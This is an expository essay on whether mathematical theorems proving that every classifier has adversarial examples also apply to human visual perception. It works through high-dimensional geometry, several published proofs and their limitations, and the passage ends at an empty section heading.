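# Whether inevitability theorems for adversarial examples apply to biological perception

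## The claim that every classifier can be fooled, and why it might cover brains

A classifier is any rule that gives each input one label. It can be a computer program that sorts photographs by the object in them, or a person who does the same by pressing buttons. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier labels it differently or wrongly. Two research groups demonstrated such inputs for machine classifiers in 2013. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) recounts how programmers then proposed one defence after another and new attacks quickly broke most of them. These failures raised the suspicion that the problem lay in classification itself rather than in any particular program. From 2018 on, several groups published inevitability theorems, which prove that every classifier meeting stated conditions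 has adversarial examples within a stated distance. People and other animals also classify what they see, so the theorems raise the question of whether brains must have adversarial examples too.

In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin gave a photograph of a peacock to a neural network, a program with a very large number of settings adjusted by training on examples. The network, which had 18 layers of processing and had trained on over a million photographs, labelled the picture "peacock". An algorithm with access to the network's settings then computed a faint pattern to add to the picture. The result looks the same as the original to a human viewer, but the network labelled it "scorpion". Other faint patterns made the network label the same picture "Rottweiler" and "toaster". According to Bastounis and colleagues, experiments suggest that all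 networks of this type have this weakness, and for almost any image.

To prove general results about such cases, mathematicians treat a picture as a point. A greyscale picture with n pixels is a list of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), which are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. All possible pictures of that size fill a cube with sides of length 1. Most of them show nothing recognizable, like the static on an untuned television. A classifier gives every point a label, which divides the cube into regions, one per label. The peacock photograph lies in the peacock region, and adding the faint pattern moves it a short distance across a boundary into the scorpion region.

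### How to measure a small change

The perturbation size, written ε, is the distance between the original picture and the changed one. Researchers measure it in at least three ways. The first, Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The second is the largest change at any single pixel, and the third is the number of pixels that changed.

The largest change to any pixel, the number of pixels changed and the Euclidean distance can disagree badly about the size of a change to a picture. Suppose a grey picture has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 is barely noticeable, and it gives a largest change of 0.01, a count of 10,000 and a Euclidean distance of 1. If the picture instead has one black pixel and only that pixel is turned white, the largest change is 1, the count is 1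 and the Euclidean distance is again 1. For scale, the two pictures of this size that lie furthest apart, all black and all white, have a Euclidean distance of √n = 100, where n is the number of pixels.

None of the three measures reflects how noticeable a change is to a person. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) say in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that their theorem bounds the numerical size of a change and not its visibility, which they call much harder to quantify. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) lay a line drawing of a parachute over an unrelated photograph. The lines change few pixels, so the change is small by the count of pixels (though it can be large by Euclidean distance), but anyone can see the parachute. The definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar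 and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if it did, nobody could make one for a human being, because changing a person's classification means changing what the person perceives.

### A different label or a wrong one

Researchers also disagree about what the new label has to be. Under the label-change definition, an adversarial example is a nearby input that gets a different label from the original. Under the error-region definition, it is a nearby input that gets a wrong label, judged by an outside standard of truth. The error region is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The peacock counts under both definitions, as the cases that worry people typically do.

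The label-change and error-region definitions give different results on a task that Elsayed and colleagues mention, deciding whether a number is prime. A flawless calculator changes its answer from "prime" to "not prime" between 13 and 14. That makes 14 an adversarial example under the label-change definition, one unit away from 13, but not under the error-region definition, since both answers are correct. A perfect classifier has no error region, but it must have label-change examples wherever the true label changes over a short distance.

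Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the definitions coincide if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the true label stays the same for every nearby input. Otherwise the definitions can give very different estimates of how vulnerable a classifier is, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region version for general use. Shafahi and colleagues use a hybrid, which compares the classifier's label for the altered picture with the true label of the original. The hybrid counts only genuine errors as long as the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

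Work on machines commonly takes human judgement as the standard of truth, but if the right label for a picture is whatever people call it, people cannot be wrong. To apply to human vision, the error-region definition therefore needs another standard, such as the object that was in front of the camera or the verdict of a viewer with plenty of time. Elsayed and colleagues took the human label of the unaltered picture as correct and assumed that their small changes could not alter the true class. They admit that this is a choice. An altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and its real class is hard to determine.

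### From any classifier to a person

The argument that the theorems cover human beings runs as follows.

1. The inevitability theorems hold for any classifier, whatever its inner workings.
2. A person who labels pictures is a classifier.
3. People label some pictures wrongly.
4. Visual input has very many dimensions, and in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of moderate size (mathematicians call this concentration of measure).
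5. So almost every picture lies close to one that the person gets wrong. People have adversarial examples.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that if the data concentrate in the sense of step 4, then for any classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, an adversary can turn nearly every input into an error with a small change. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier arrives at its labels, so the generality in step 1 is justified. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the size of the change for a simple case, in which the inputs are strings of zeros and ones and every string is equally likely. With strings 10,000 digits long and an initial error rate of 1%, an adversary who can flip about 117 digits can raise the error rate to 50%.

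Two groups extended the claim to humans. Fawzi and colleagues argued that if a smooth process with many independent degrees of freedom generates natural images, then small changes exist that fool people on any classification task over those images. Dai and Gifford's theorem covers all possible images and makes no assumption about which ones occur in nature, so they argue that it must apply to human vision. Because the theorem uses the label-change definition, it does not need step 3 and would apply even to a person who never made a mistake.

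*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls the opposite position, that humans have no adversarial examples, the crocodile conjecture. The conjecture allows for errors in human vision. People often get hard photographs wrong, but a hard photograph is not made by slightly changing an easy one. Optical illusions are a poor counterexample for a similar reason. Elsayed and colleagues observe that illusions generally do not resemble small changes to natural images.

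### The premises that need testing

Step 2 idealises people somewhat. The theorems assume a fixed rule that gives every point of the cube one label, but a person may give the same picture different answers on different days, or decline to answer. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier with a "don't know" option can escape their guarantee, because its labelled regions may then be very small. An adversary could still do harm by pushing good pictures into "don't know".

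A theorem can guarantee an adversarial example within some distance of an image without that distance being small. If the distance is larger than the space of images, the guarantee is true but uninformative. The main bound that Shafahi and colleagues prove on the cube has this problem when distance is measured by the largest change to any single pixel. No pixel can change by more than 1, and for changes smaller than that, the bound becomes vacuous when n, the number of pixels, is large.

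Fawzi and colleagues estimated their bound for a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a program that generates similar pictures as a stand-in for the real source. They found that, for any classifier, some change no larger than about a tenth of the size of a typical picture must alter the label for a quarter of the pictures. For an actual network, a change of 0.00023 of that size was enough, over 400 times less. The theorem therefore leaves most of that network's fragility unexplained. An observer could also obey the theorem and still be hundreds of times harder to fool than the network, which may be roughly true of people.

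Apart from Dai and Gifford's result, each of these theorems assumes something about which inputs occur and how often. Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds, and the others then in the literature, do not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. Mahloujifar and colleagues left to future work the question of whether real images concentrate in the way their proof needs. The version by Shafahi and colleagues allows any distribution, but its bound weakens as the images in a class cluster more tightly, and they consider it impossible to know the exact properties of real-world images. If photographs of peacocks occupy a small enough region of the cube, the bound allows nearly all of them to be safe.

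Under the error-region definition, the error premise holds only if a person's mistakes take up a large enough share of the distribution in question. Misreading murky snapshots does not show that a person meets this condition for clear photographs.

Finally, step 4 counts dimensions, and it is not obvious where to count them. The number n in the theorems is the number of values in the picture on the screen, but the eye changes that picture before it reaches the brain. The cornea and lens blur the finest detail as they focus light on the retina, where receptor cells turn the light into signals. Ganglion cells combine these signals and send the result along the optic nerve. At the fovea, the small area at the centre of gaze, each ganglion cell draws on very few receptors, so detail survives. Towards the periphery, each one pools signals from a wider patch, so vision is less sharp. Elsayed and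 colleagues write that a change to a picture that takes sharp peripheral vision to detect would have no impact on human perception. Some of the directions in which an adversary could move a picture on the screen are therefore useless against viewers who keep their gaze fixed, though viewers who look around bring new parts of the picture onto the fovea.

### What follows if a premise fails

If one of these conditions fails for human vision, people could still be either robust or easy to fool, because a theorem of the form "if the data are like this, every classifier is vulnerable" implies nothing about classifiers whose data are different. A classifier can also be easier to fool than the geometry of its data requires. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged a well-known set of small images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that, after adjusting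 for the larger scale of the images, this makes no real difference to the best robustness any classifier could achieve. Yet a network with ordinary training was far easier to fool on the enlarged digits than on the originals, and they attributed the extra weakness to the training.

The valid inference goes the other way, from experiments on people to a conclusion about natural images. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision is robust to small changes, then their assumption about the data must be false, and no smooth, high-dimensional process can correctly model natural images.

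A second gap is that an adversarial example can exist without anyone being able to find it. Most of these proofs compare volumes. They show that the points far from every error fill too little of the space to hold more than a few of the inputs, but they don't show how to get from a particular input to the nearest error. Bastounis and colleagues treat inevitability and computability as separate questions, and their table of a dozen results lists the theorems of Fawzi and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues without an algorithm. Finding an adversarial example may take so much computation that no attack succeeds in practice. For some distributions, however, such as those whose coordinates vary independently, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that run in a reasonable time.

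Random changes are much less likely than computed ones to fool a classifier. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one that causes an error, and Bastounis and colleagues report that networks that fail under a computed change typically withstand random changes of the same size. The same could be true of people. If it is, someone might look at things through rain, dust and bad light for a lifetime and never see an adversarial example, and the fact that nobody remembers seeing one is weak evidence that there are none.

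It is harder to search for images that fool a brain than for images that fool a network, because the usual algorithms work from a network's complete wiring and settings, and no one has those for a human visual system. The search is still possible because a change computed against one network often fools others that the attacker has never examined, and computing it against several networks at once makes this more likely. An experimenter can therefore use networks to build a picture and then show it to a person.

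## How high-dimensional geometry forces errors to lie nearby

The argument that people must have adversarial examples depends on the claim that a classifier can make very few errors and still have one close to almost every input. This is possible in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a region that makes up 1% of the space can lie close to almost every point. On the floor of a room, by contrast, a stain that covers 1% of the area is far from most of the rest.

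### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions consists of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. By symmetry, each of these squares averages 1/n over random points on the sphere. Bastounis and colleagues use this average to bound the coordinates with Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average at most one time in k. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000. With k = 100, the square of the first coordinate exceeds 0.01 at most one time in 100, so the first coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1 for at least 99% of points. If the first coordinate measures how far north a point is, nearly all points lie in a band around the equator.

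Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, and the true band is much thinner. In many dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point almost exactly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.01 here, so about 99.7% of points lie within 0.03 of the equator. The same is true of the equator for any other pole fixed in advance.

Now colour the southern half of the sphere and extend the colour northwards by 0.03 along the surface. On an ordinary globe of radius 1 this adds 1.5% of the surface. In 10,000 dimensions it colours nearly everything, because most of the northern half lies in the strip just above the equator. Shafahi and colleagues use a known bound, by which a half-sphere extended by a distance ε covers at least

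1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the whole. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.03 that comes to 99.3%.

A classifier's regions need not be half-spheres, but the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, which goes back to Paul Lévy, covers regions of any shape. Any region covering half of the sphere grows at least as fast as a half-sphere when expanded outward, since a ragged region has more border to grow from. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99.3% of all points on the sphere therefore lie within 0.03 of any such region. The theorems apply to any classifier because the bound depends only on how much of the sphere lies on each side of the border, not on the border's shape.

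Bastounis and colleagues apply this to a simple task in which points north of the equator belong to class A and points south of it to class B. A classifier that uses the sign of the first coordinate makes no errors, yet nearly every point is close to one with the other label. Those nearby points are adversarial examples only under the label-change definition, because the classifier labels them correctly.

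### How a few errors come close to every point

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a task without this ambiguity. The data lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. An attacker who moves a point along its own sphere cannot change its true label, so any change from a correct classification is an error.

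Their theorem bounds the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. Call the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong μ. Among all sets of that size, the one that keeps the greatest average distance from everything else is a round cap centred on a pole, by a result from the 1970s. A classifier can therefore do no better than to collect all its errors in a cap. Because each coordinate behaves like a normal random number with standard deviation 1/√n, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere reaches down to where the first coordinate is 2.33/√n. In 500 dimensions that is about 0.10. A typical point sits near the equator, so it is roughly 0.10 away from the cap. In general the average distance is about

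Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a normal curve leaves a share μ. For comparison, two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and when Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points in 500 dimensions, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

The formula also shows that robustness increases slowly as accuracy improves. In 500 dimensions, doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires going from 2.33 to 4.65 standard deviations, which cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. At a fixed error rate, the distance shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added.

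Gilmer and colleagues then trained networks on the task. One of them, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, saw 50 million training points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack still found errors on the sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.23 for a classifier that errs once in 10 million points. They also trained 60 networks of three different designs, and whenever a network erred often enough for them to measure its error rate, its average distance was close to the theorem's upper limit. The largest network, with 29 million parameters, did no better than a far simpler one.

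The simpler design's border is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) with 500 coefficients, and it is free of errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, the network got all the coefficients right, so it had no adversarial examples and the theorem did not apply to it. With one million training points, it still made no error on 20 million new points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range, and an attacker could find errors. Random testing would not have told the two networks apart. The same difficulty arises for a human observer who has never been seen to make a mistake on some task, because the theorem's guarantee holds if the observer's error rate is one in a billion but not if it is zero.

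Real images are not arranged as symmetrically as points on a sphere, so Gilmer and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, which vary a great deal along a few directions in the space of pictures and very little along most others. Cutting off the far end of the direction with the most variation gave a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from them. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a classifier with about the same accuracy and five times the robustness. A cut across a direction with little variation gave a set that contains only 0.01% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 0.084. An observer's error rate on such data therefore does not determine how close the errors are.

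### The proof for all possible pictures

The possible images form a cube, where the slowest-growing shape, if there is one, depends on its volume and on how far it is widened. So no single shape plays the role that the half-sphere plays on the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the normal distribution, for which the slowest-growing sets are known to be those on one side of a flat cut. A set that holds half of the probability holds at least Φ(r) after being widened by r, where Φ(r) is the share of a normal curve that lies below r standard deviations.

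To get from there to pictures, they draw n independent normal random numbers and pass each one through the function Φ, which turns it into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The n results are the pixels of a picture chosen uniformly from the cube. The function is nowhere steeper than 1/√(2π), about 0.40, so two points that were r apart end up at most 0.40r apart. A move of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as a move of 2.51ε did before. Any set that fills half of the cube, widened by ε, fills at least Φ(2.51ε) of it, and the part left over is smaller than

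exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The rest of the proof turns this statement about volumes into one about classification.

1. Choose a label, say "cat", to which the classifier gives at most half of the cube. At most one label can fail to meet this condition.
2. Everything outside the cat region then fills at least half of the cube. Widen it by ε. At most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube stays uncovered.
3. The uncovered points are the safe ones. The classifier calls them "cat", and no point within ε of them has another label. A picture of a cat that lies anywhere else is either misclassified already or within ε of a picture with another label.
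4. Volume is not yet probability, because pictures of cats may crowd into some parts of the cube. The density bound U is the highest density that they reach, relative to uniformly random pictures. A region with a given share of the volume can hold at most U times that share of the cat pictures.
5. The share of cat pictures that are misclassified or attackable is therefore at least 1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

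The paper's preprint gives a stronger formula, with exp(−2πε²) instead of the exp(−πε²) above. The stronger formula does not follow from the preceding inequality, because the end of the proof uses e^(−x²) instead of e^(−x²/2) in an estimate for the tail of the normal curve. The introduction and the later existence theorem have the correct exponent.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 1 − 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the pictures in the class are misclassified or attackable. (The misprinted formula would give 99.97%.) In a picture with a million pixels, a Euclidean change of 1 is a root-mean-square change of 0.001 per pixel, or 0.1% of the range from black to white. This is about a quarter of the smallest step that a screen with 256 grey levels can show, which is about 0.4% of the range.

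A simple classifier shows why the figure is plausible. Suppose it calls a picture "bright" if the average pixel is above one half and "dark" otherwise. Random variations in a million pixels mostly cancel out, so the average is typically within about 0.0003 of one half. An attacker who makes every pixel 0.001 brighter raises the average by the full 0.001, which leaves only about 0.03% of pictures "dark". The theorem allows up to 0.7%, which is fairly close.

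### What the density bound does to the guarantee

U = 1 describes a class in which every possible picture is equally likely, so its members look like static. If two classes never overlap, one of them has to fit into half of the cube or less, so its U is at least 2. At U = 2, the bound at ε = 1 falls only to 98.6%. Once U passes about 145, the bound at ε = 1 is below zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that distance.

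The largest U the theorem can handle grows very quickly with ε. At ε = 10, a root-mean-square change of 1% on a million pixels, the guarantee holds for any U up to about 10¹³⁸. Static in which no pixel falls in the darkest thousandth of the range looks the same as ordinary static, but with a million pixels its U is about 10⁴³⁴, so the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.

This class is not meaningfully safer. Each of its pictures lies within about 0.58 of a picture of ordinary static, which an attacker can nearly always push over a border with a change of 1, so a total change of about 1.58 is nearly always enough. When U is large, this proof no longer guarantees that the pictures are vulnerable, but they still may be. For photographs, whether the theorem guarantees anything depends on the size of U.

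Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version that does not depend on U. It guarantees only that some picture in the class is attackable, and it holds if the class takes up at least ½·exp(−πε²) of the cube, which is 2.2% for ε = 1. The proof widens the class until it fills more than half of the cube. The classifier's region for the class fills less than half, so part of the widened class must fall in another label's region. This is a weak guarantee about vision, since one attackable cat picture among billions would satisfy it. It can also be trivial. At ε = √n, any class that contains a cube with sides of 0.043 meets the condition, but √n is the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one, and a change of that size can turn any picture into any other.

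The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of ε. If the attacker may change only a limited number of pixels, by any amount, a separate theorem gives the share of vulnerable pictures as at least 1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/n), where ε is now the number of pixels changed. With U = 1 and a million pixels, changing about 2,300 of them is enough to make at least 99% of pictures vulnerable. When the limit is on the largest change to any single pixel, the theorem for the cube guarantees almost nothing, and a classifier that looks at only one pixel shows why. If it answers "dark" when that pixel is below one half, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 can reverse the label only when the pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. That is a fifth of all pictures, whether there are a hundred pixels or a million. Shafahi and colleagues note that sets of this kind exist and conclude that the weakness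 lies in the cube itself and not in their proof.

### The same argument in other spaces

The first results covered spheres and cubes, and two later ones replaced these with general conditions. Mahloujifar and colleagues use concentration instead of an isoperimetric inequality. A space is concentrated if, for every set that holds at least half of the probability, nearly all of the space lies within a distance b of that set.

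Suppose the classifier errs on slightly more than 1% of inputs, and that widening any region that fills at least half of the space by a distance b makes it cover at least 99%. The errors widened by b must then cover more than half of the space, which can be proved by contradiction. If they covered half or less, the remainder would fill at least half, and widening the remainder by b would cover at least 99% of the space. The 1% or less left over would be too small to hold all the errors, so some input in the remainder would lie within b of an error. This is impossible, because the widened error region already includes every such input. Since the errors widened by b cover more than half of the space, widening them by b again covers at least 99% of it, so at least 99% of inputs lie within 2b of an error.

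The general bound is less precise. For inputs with 10,000 independent parts and an error rate of 1%, the general bound has an attacker changing about 230 parts to raise the error rate to 50%, compared with 117 under the exact inequality that Diochnos and colleagues used for strings of zeros and ones. But the general bound allows parts of any kind, each with its own distribution, as long as they are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so the result does not cover photographs directly. Mahloujifar and colleagues list other concentrated spaces, including the set of all rotations and the set of all orderings of n objects. In all of these, the change needed, relative to the size of the space, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The fast attacks in *Computational Concentration of Measure* work on independent parts even if the initial error rate is small, provided that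 it does not fall faster than some power of 1/n.

The "error" set in this proof can be any region that is not too small under the distribution in question. If it were the set of pictures that a particular person calls "dog", the proof would imply that most pictures lie near one of those.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, starts from a condition on how probability can move around. Imagine the pictures of a class as a heap of sand spread over the space. Reshaping the heap takes work, and the condition limits the typical distance that the sand has to travel to σ√(2D). Here D measures how much the new heap differs from the old one (statisticians call it relative entropy), and σ is a constant that belongs to the class, roughly its natural spread. Now let the new heap consist only of the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. In that case D equals ln(1/err), where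 err is the error rate on the class. All the sand has travelled to errors, so a typical picture lies within

σ · √(2 ln(1/err))

of an error. With an error rate of 1% the distance is 3.0σ, and with one error in a million it is 5.3σ. At twice the critical distance, the classifier's accuracy under attack is no higher than its original error rate. For a perfect classifier the formula gives infinity, so there is no guarantee.

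The sphere satisfies Dohmatob's condition with σ = 1/√(n − 1). For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this gives a bound of 0.14, looser than the 0.10 that follows from the cap. The cube satisfies the condition with σ = 0.40, by the same function Φ that Shafahi and colleagues used. The condition also covers the images that Fawzi and colleagues assume, which a smooth process generates from normal random numbers. A stretched normal distribution satisfies it with σ equal to the standard deviation in the longest direction. That fits what Gilmer and colleagues saw with the digits, where errors at the end of the longest direction could be far from nearly everything.

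Dohmatob's paper incorrectly extends its result to attacks that limit the largest change to any single feature, claiming that the critical distance shrinks by a further factor of √n. Suppose a class has 10,000 independent standard normal features, and a classifier errs whenever the first feature is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. By the formula, a change of 0.06 to every feature should bring accuracy down to 1%. But only the change to the first feature matters, and it lowers the effective threshold from 2.33 to 2.27, so accuracy stays near 99%. As with the one-pixel classifier, errors depend on a single feature, which is why a theorem for Euclidean distance cannot simply be restated for the largest change per pixel.

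Dohmatob also trained a network on the handwritten digits to 98% accuracy. As the permitted change per pixel grew, its accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed. He takes this as a hint that the digits might be concentrated. The hint is weak because a network's accuracy can collapse for other reasons, and the error set that Gilmer and colleagues built from the same digits shows that a 1% error rate does not force errors to be that close.

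### Any classifier, or only some networks

All the results so far hold for every classifier, but only for restricted inputs, and the restriction can be severe. Dohmatob describes a task, devised by Tsipras and colleagues in 2018, in which a label is either plus or minus. One feature matches the label 70% of the time. Many others are almost pure noise, each only weakly correlated with the label. Averaging the noisy features gives the right answer nearly every time, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting each one a tiny amount. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this task has at most 2.3% accuracy under such an attack. A classifier that relied only on the first feature would be right just 70% of the time but would hardly be vulnerable.

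Greater accuracy makes a classifier easier to fool on this task but harder to fool on the spheres studied by Gilmer and colleagues. Both results are theorems about any classifier, and they differ because the data differ. We therefore cannot infer from a person's high accuracy alone whether that person is robust or fragile.

Other theorems restrict the classifier instead. The simplest concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Bastounis and colleagues show that if an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by nε times the average size of a weight, where n is the number of pixels. With enough pixels, invisible changes to individual pixels add up to a large change in the sum. The calculation needs no assumption about the pictures,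 but it needs the classifier to be linear, or nearly linear for small changes.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved a theorem of this kind for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture. The theorem assumes the weights are random, as they are before training. The proof considers every rotation of one picture in the space of inputs. Random weights have no preferred direction, so giving the network a rotated picture is equivalent to giving the original picture to a newly drawn network. In one version of the theorem, each unit's output changes sign when its input does, so exactly half of the rotated copies get each label. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every copy lies close to one with the opposite label.

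Gilmer and colleagues show that most inputs to a fixed classifier are near an error, whereas Daniely shows that most networks have an adversarial example near a fixed input. His result applies to networks whose weights are drawn at random from a particular distribution, and training changes those weights. It also depends on how many values the picture has at each position. With many values, the adversarial change is small compared with the picture. With only three, as in an ordinary colour photograph, the formula gives a change larger than the picture, so the result no longer guarantees a small one.

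This implies nothing about human or animal visual systems. Evolution, growth and experience shape the connections in a brain, and no theorem shows that the outcome resembles a random draw. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues also includes a result that, for networks of a given size, there are tasks on which every accurate network is unstable, while a larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same task. Instability caused by the size limit of one design is no reason to expect instability in another.

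Bastounis and colleagues sort a dozen such results by classifier, data and distance. The comparison below sorts the theorems in much the same way and adds what "adversarial example" means in each.

| Result | Classifiers covered | Inputs assumed | What counts as adversarial | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Any that makes some errors | Spread evenly over two spheres | Nearby wrong label | Euclidean |
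| Shafahi and colleagues | Any that labels every point | Any class with a limited density bound U | Nearby label other than the original's true class | Euclidean, largest change, number of pixels |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Any | Images from a smooth process fed with normal random numbers | Nearby different label | Euclidean |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Any that makes some errors | All strings of zeros and ones, equally likely | Nearby wrong label | Number of digits changed |
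| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any whose error rate is not too small | Any concentrated distribution | Nearby wrong label | Any in which the inputs concentrate |
| Dohmatob | Any that errs on the class | Classes that satisfy the transport condition | Nearby label other than the original's true class | Euclidean, or along the surface on which the data lie |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Any with high accuracy | One artificial task with many weak features | Nearby label other than the original's true class | Largest change |
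| Daniely | Networks with random weights | Any one fixed input | Nearby different label | Euclidean |

The theorems in every row of the table but the last could apply to a person. Of these, Dai and Gifford's needs the fewest further assumptions, because the others all assume properties of the inputs that nobody has shown natural images to have.

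## A theorem applied to a person at a screen

The theorem that Dai and Gifford apply to human vision gives equal weight to every picture that a screen of a given size can show. Each picture is n by n pixels. Each pixel has one or more colour channels (three for red, green and blue), and each channel takes one of a fixed number of values, 256 on an ordinary 8-bit screen. The number of possible pictures is finite, but for colour pictures of 1000 by 1000 pixels it has more than 7 million digits.

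Dai and Gifford define a class as the set of pictures that share a label, and call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one picture and no more than half of all pictures. At most one class can be larger than that. Their theorem limits the fraction of pictures in an interesting class that are safe, meaning that every picture within a certain distance has the same label. For any positive number c, the fraction safe against changes to cn + 2 pixels is less than 2·exp(−2c²).

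### A person, a monitor and a list of answers

A classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, but a person may not, so Dai and Gifford describe a device that fixes the person's first answer to each picture. The person sits in a room with a monitor and a set of labels. When a picture arrives, a computer checks whether the same picture has arrived before and, if so, returns the stored answer. Otherwise the monitor displays the picture, the person picks one label or none, and the computer stores the answer. Dai and Gifford point out that someone could build this device.

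However, nobody could live long enough to complete the list. The theorem is about the complete list, so for nearly all pictures it concerns the answer the person would give if shown the picture. The device also records the person's first answer, which might have been different a minute later, so some differences between neighbouring pictures may be due to chance.

Dai and Gifford assume that the person leaves at least half of all pictures unlabelled. Nearly all pictures look like static, so the assumption holds for anyone who has no label that fits static. The labelled pictures together then form an interesting class, and a small change can turn nearly any of them into one that the person leaves unlabelled.

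This assumption matters little. If one of the labels is "static", that label takes up most of the space and all the others are interesting. If the person must always answer "cat" or "dog", the rarer answer forms an interesting class, although most answers will be guesses about static. The theorem doesn't apply only if the person gives every picture the same answer.

The theorem does not determine the new answer. A changed picture of a cat may get no label, which for a person means no longer being able to make out the cat. The theorem does not imply that the person will see a dog instead.

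### Why few pictures are safe

The proof treats each picture as a point and joins two points with a line if their pictures differ in exactly one channel value. Black-and-white pictures of four pixels give 16 points, each joined to four others. Colour pictures of 1000 by 1000 pixels have 3 million channel values, and each can change to 255 others, so every point has 765 million neighbours. The smallest number of steps between two pictures is the number of channel values in which they differ. Dai and Gifford count changed pixels instead, by joining pictures that differ in a single pixel, whichever of its channels change.

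Sets of points grow very quickly in such a graph. Take any set and add everything within k steps of it. As long as the result is no more than half of all pictures, the set has grown by a factor of at least

½ · exp(2(k − 1)²/N),

where N is the number of places at which pictures can differ. With N = 1 million pixels and k = 1,630, the factor is just over 100. The rest of the proof is a contradiction.

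1. Take the labelled pictures, which make up at most half of the total.
2. Call a labelled picture safe if every picture within 1,630 pixel changes of it is also labelled.
3. Suppose that 1% or more of the labelled pictures are safe. Adding everything within 1,630 steps of them would make the set more than 100 times larger, so it would contain more pictures than there are labelled ones.
4. By the definition of "safe", everything in the enlarged set is labelled. A set of labelled pictures cannot outnumber the labelled pictures, so fewer than 1% are safe.

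For 99% of labelled colour pictures of this size, then, changing about 1,630 of the million pixels, or 0.16%, is enough. This number grows in proportion to the picture's width, while the total number of pixels grows with the square of the width, so the share shrinks as resolution rises. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the share is 1.65%.

Black-and-white pictures of a million pixels show where a number of this size comes from. Suppose a classifier answers "dark" if fewer than half of the pixels are white. A random picture has 500,000 white pixels, give or take about 500, so the typical "dark" picture is only a few hundred pixels from the border. Changing 1,290 pixels can reverse 99% of the "dark" answers. Dai and Gifford prove that a similar rule for colour pictures, which adds up all the channel values, also comes within a constant factor of the theorem's limit. Proving a much stronger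 guarantee for people would therefore require some fact about people.

The argument works for a class of any size, because smaller sets grow by factors at least as large. The size of the accepted set for "cat" therefore doesn't matter, and the argument avoids the density bound that weakens the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues when a class occupies little of the space.

### The same guarantee in Euclidean distance

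Dai and Gifford give a second proof for Euclidean distance, using the continuous cube. They surround each screen picture with a small box of continuous pictures, so that the boxes fill the cube, and give each box the label of its screen picture. From a random point in the box of a labelled picture, a move of 3.3 reaches a box with a different label in at least 99% of cases. For a colour picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels at 8 bits, rounding to the nearest screen picture adds at most 6.8 at each end, so the total is at most about 17. Two random pictures of this size are about 707 apart, or 42 times as far.

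Most of the 17 comes from rounding. With 16 bits per channel, the rounding almost disappears and the total falls to 3.3, whatever the number of pixels. Dai and Gifford accordingly state in *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers* that robustness falls as bit depth rises. Even 3.3 is higher than necessary, because the inequality they start from includes a factor of 2.51 that they later drop. Keeping it lowers the 3.3 to 1.3.

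### Which pictures "most" refers to

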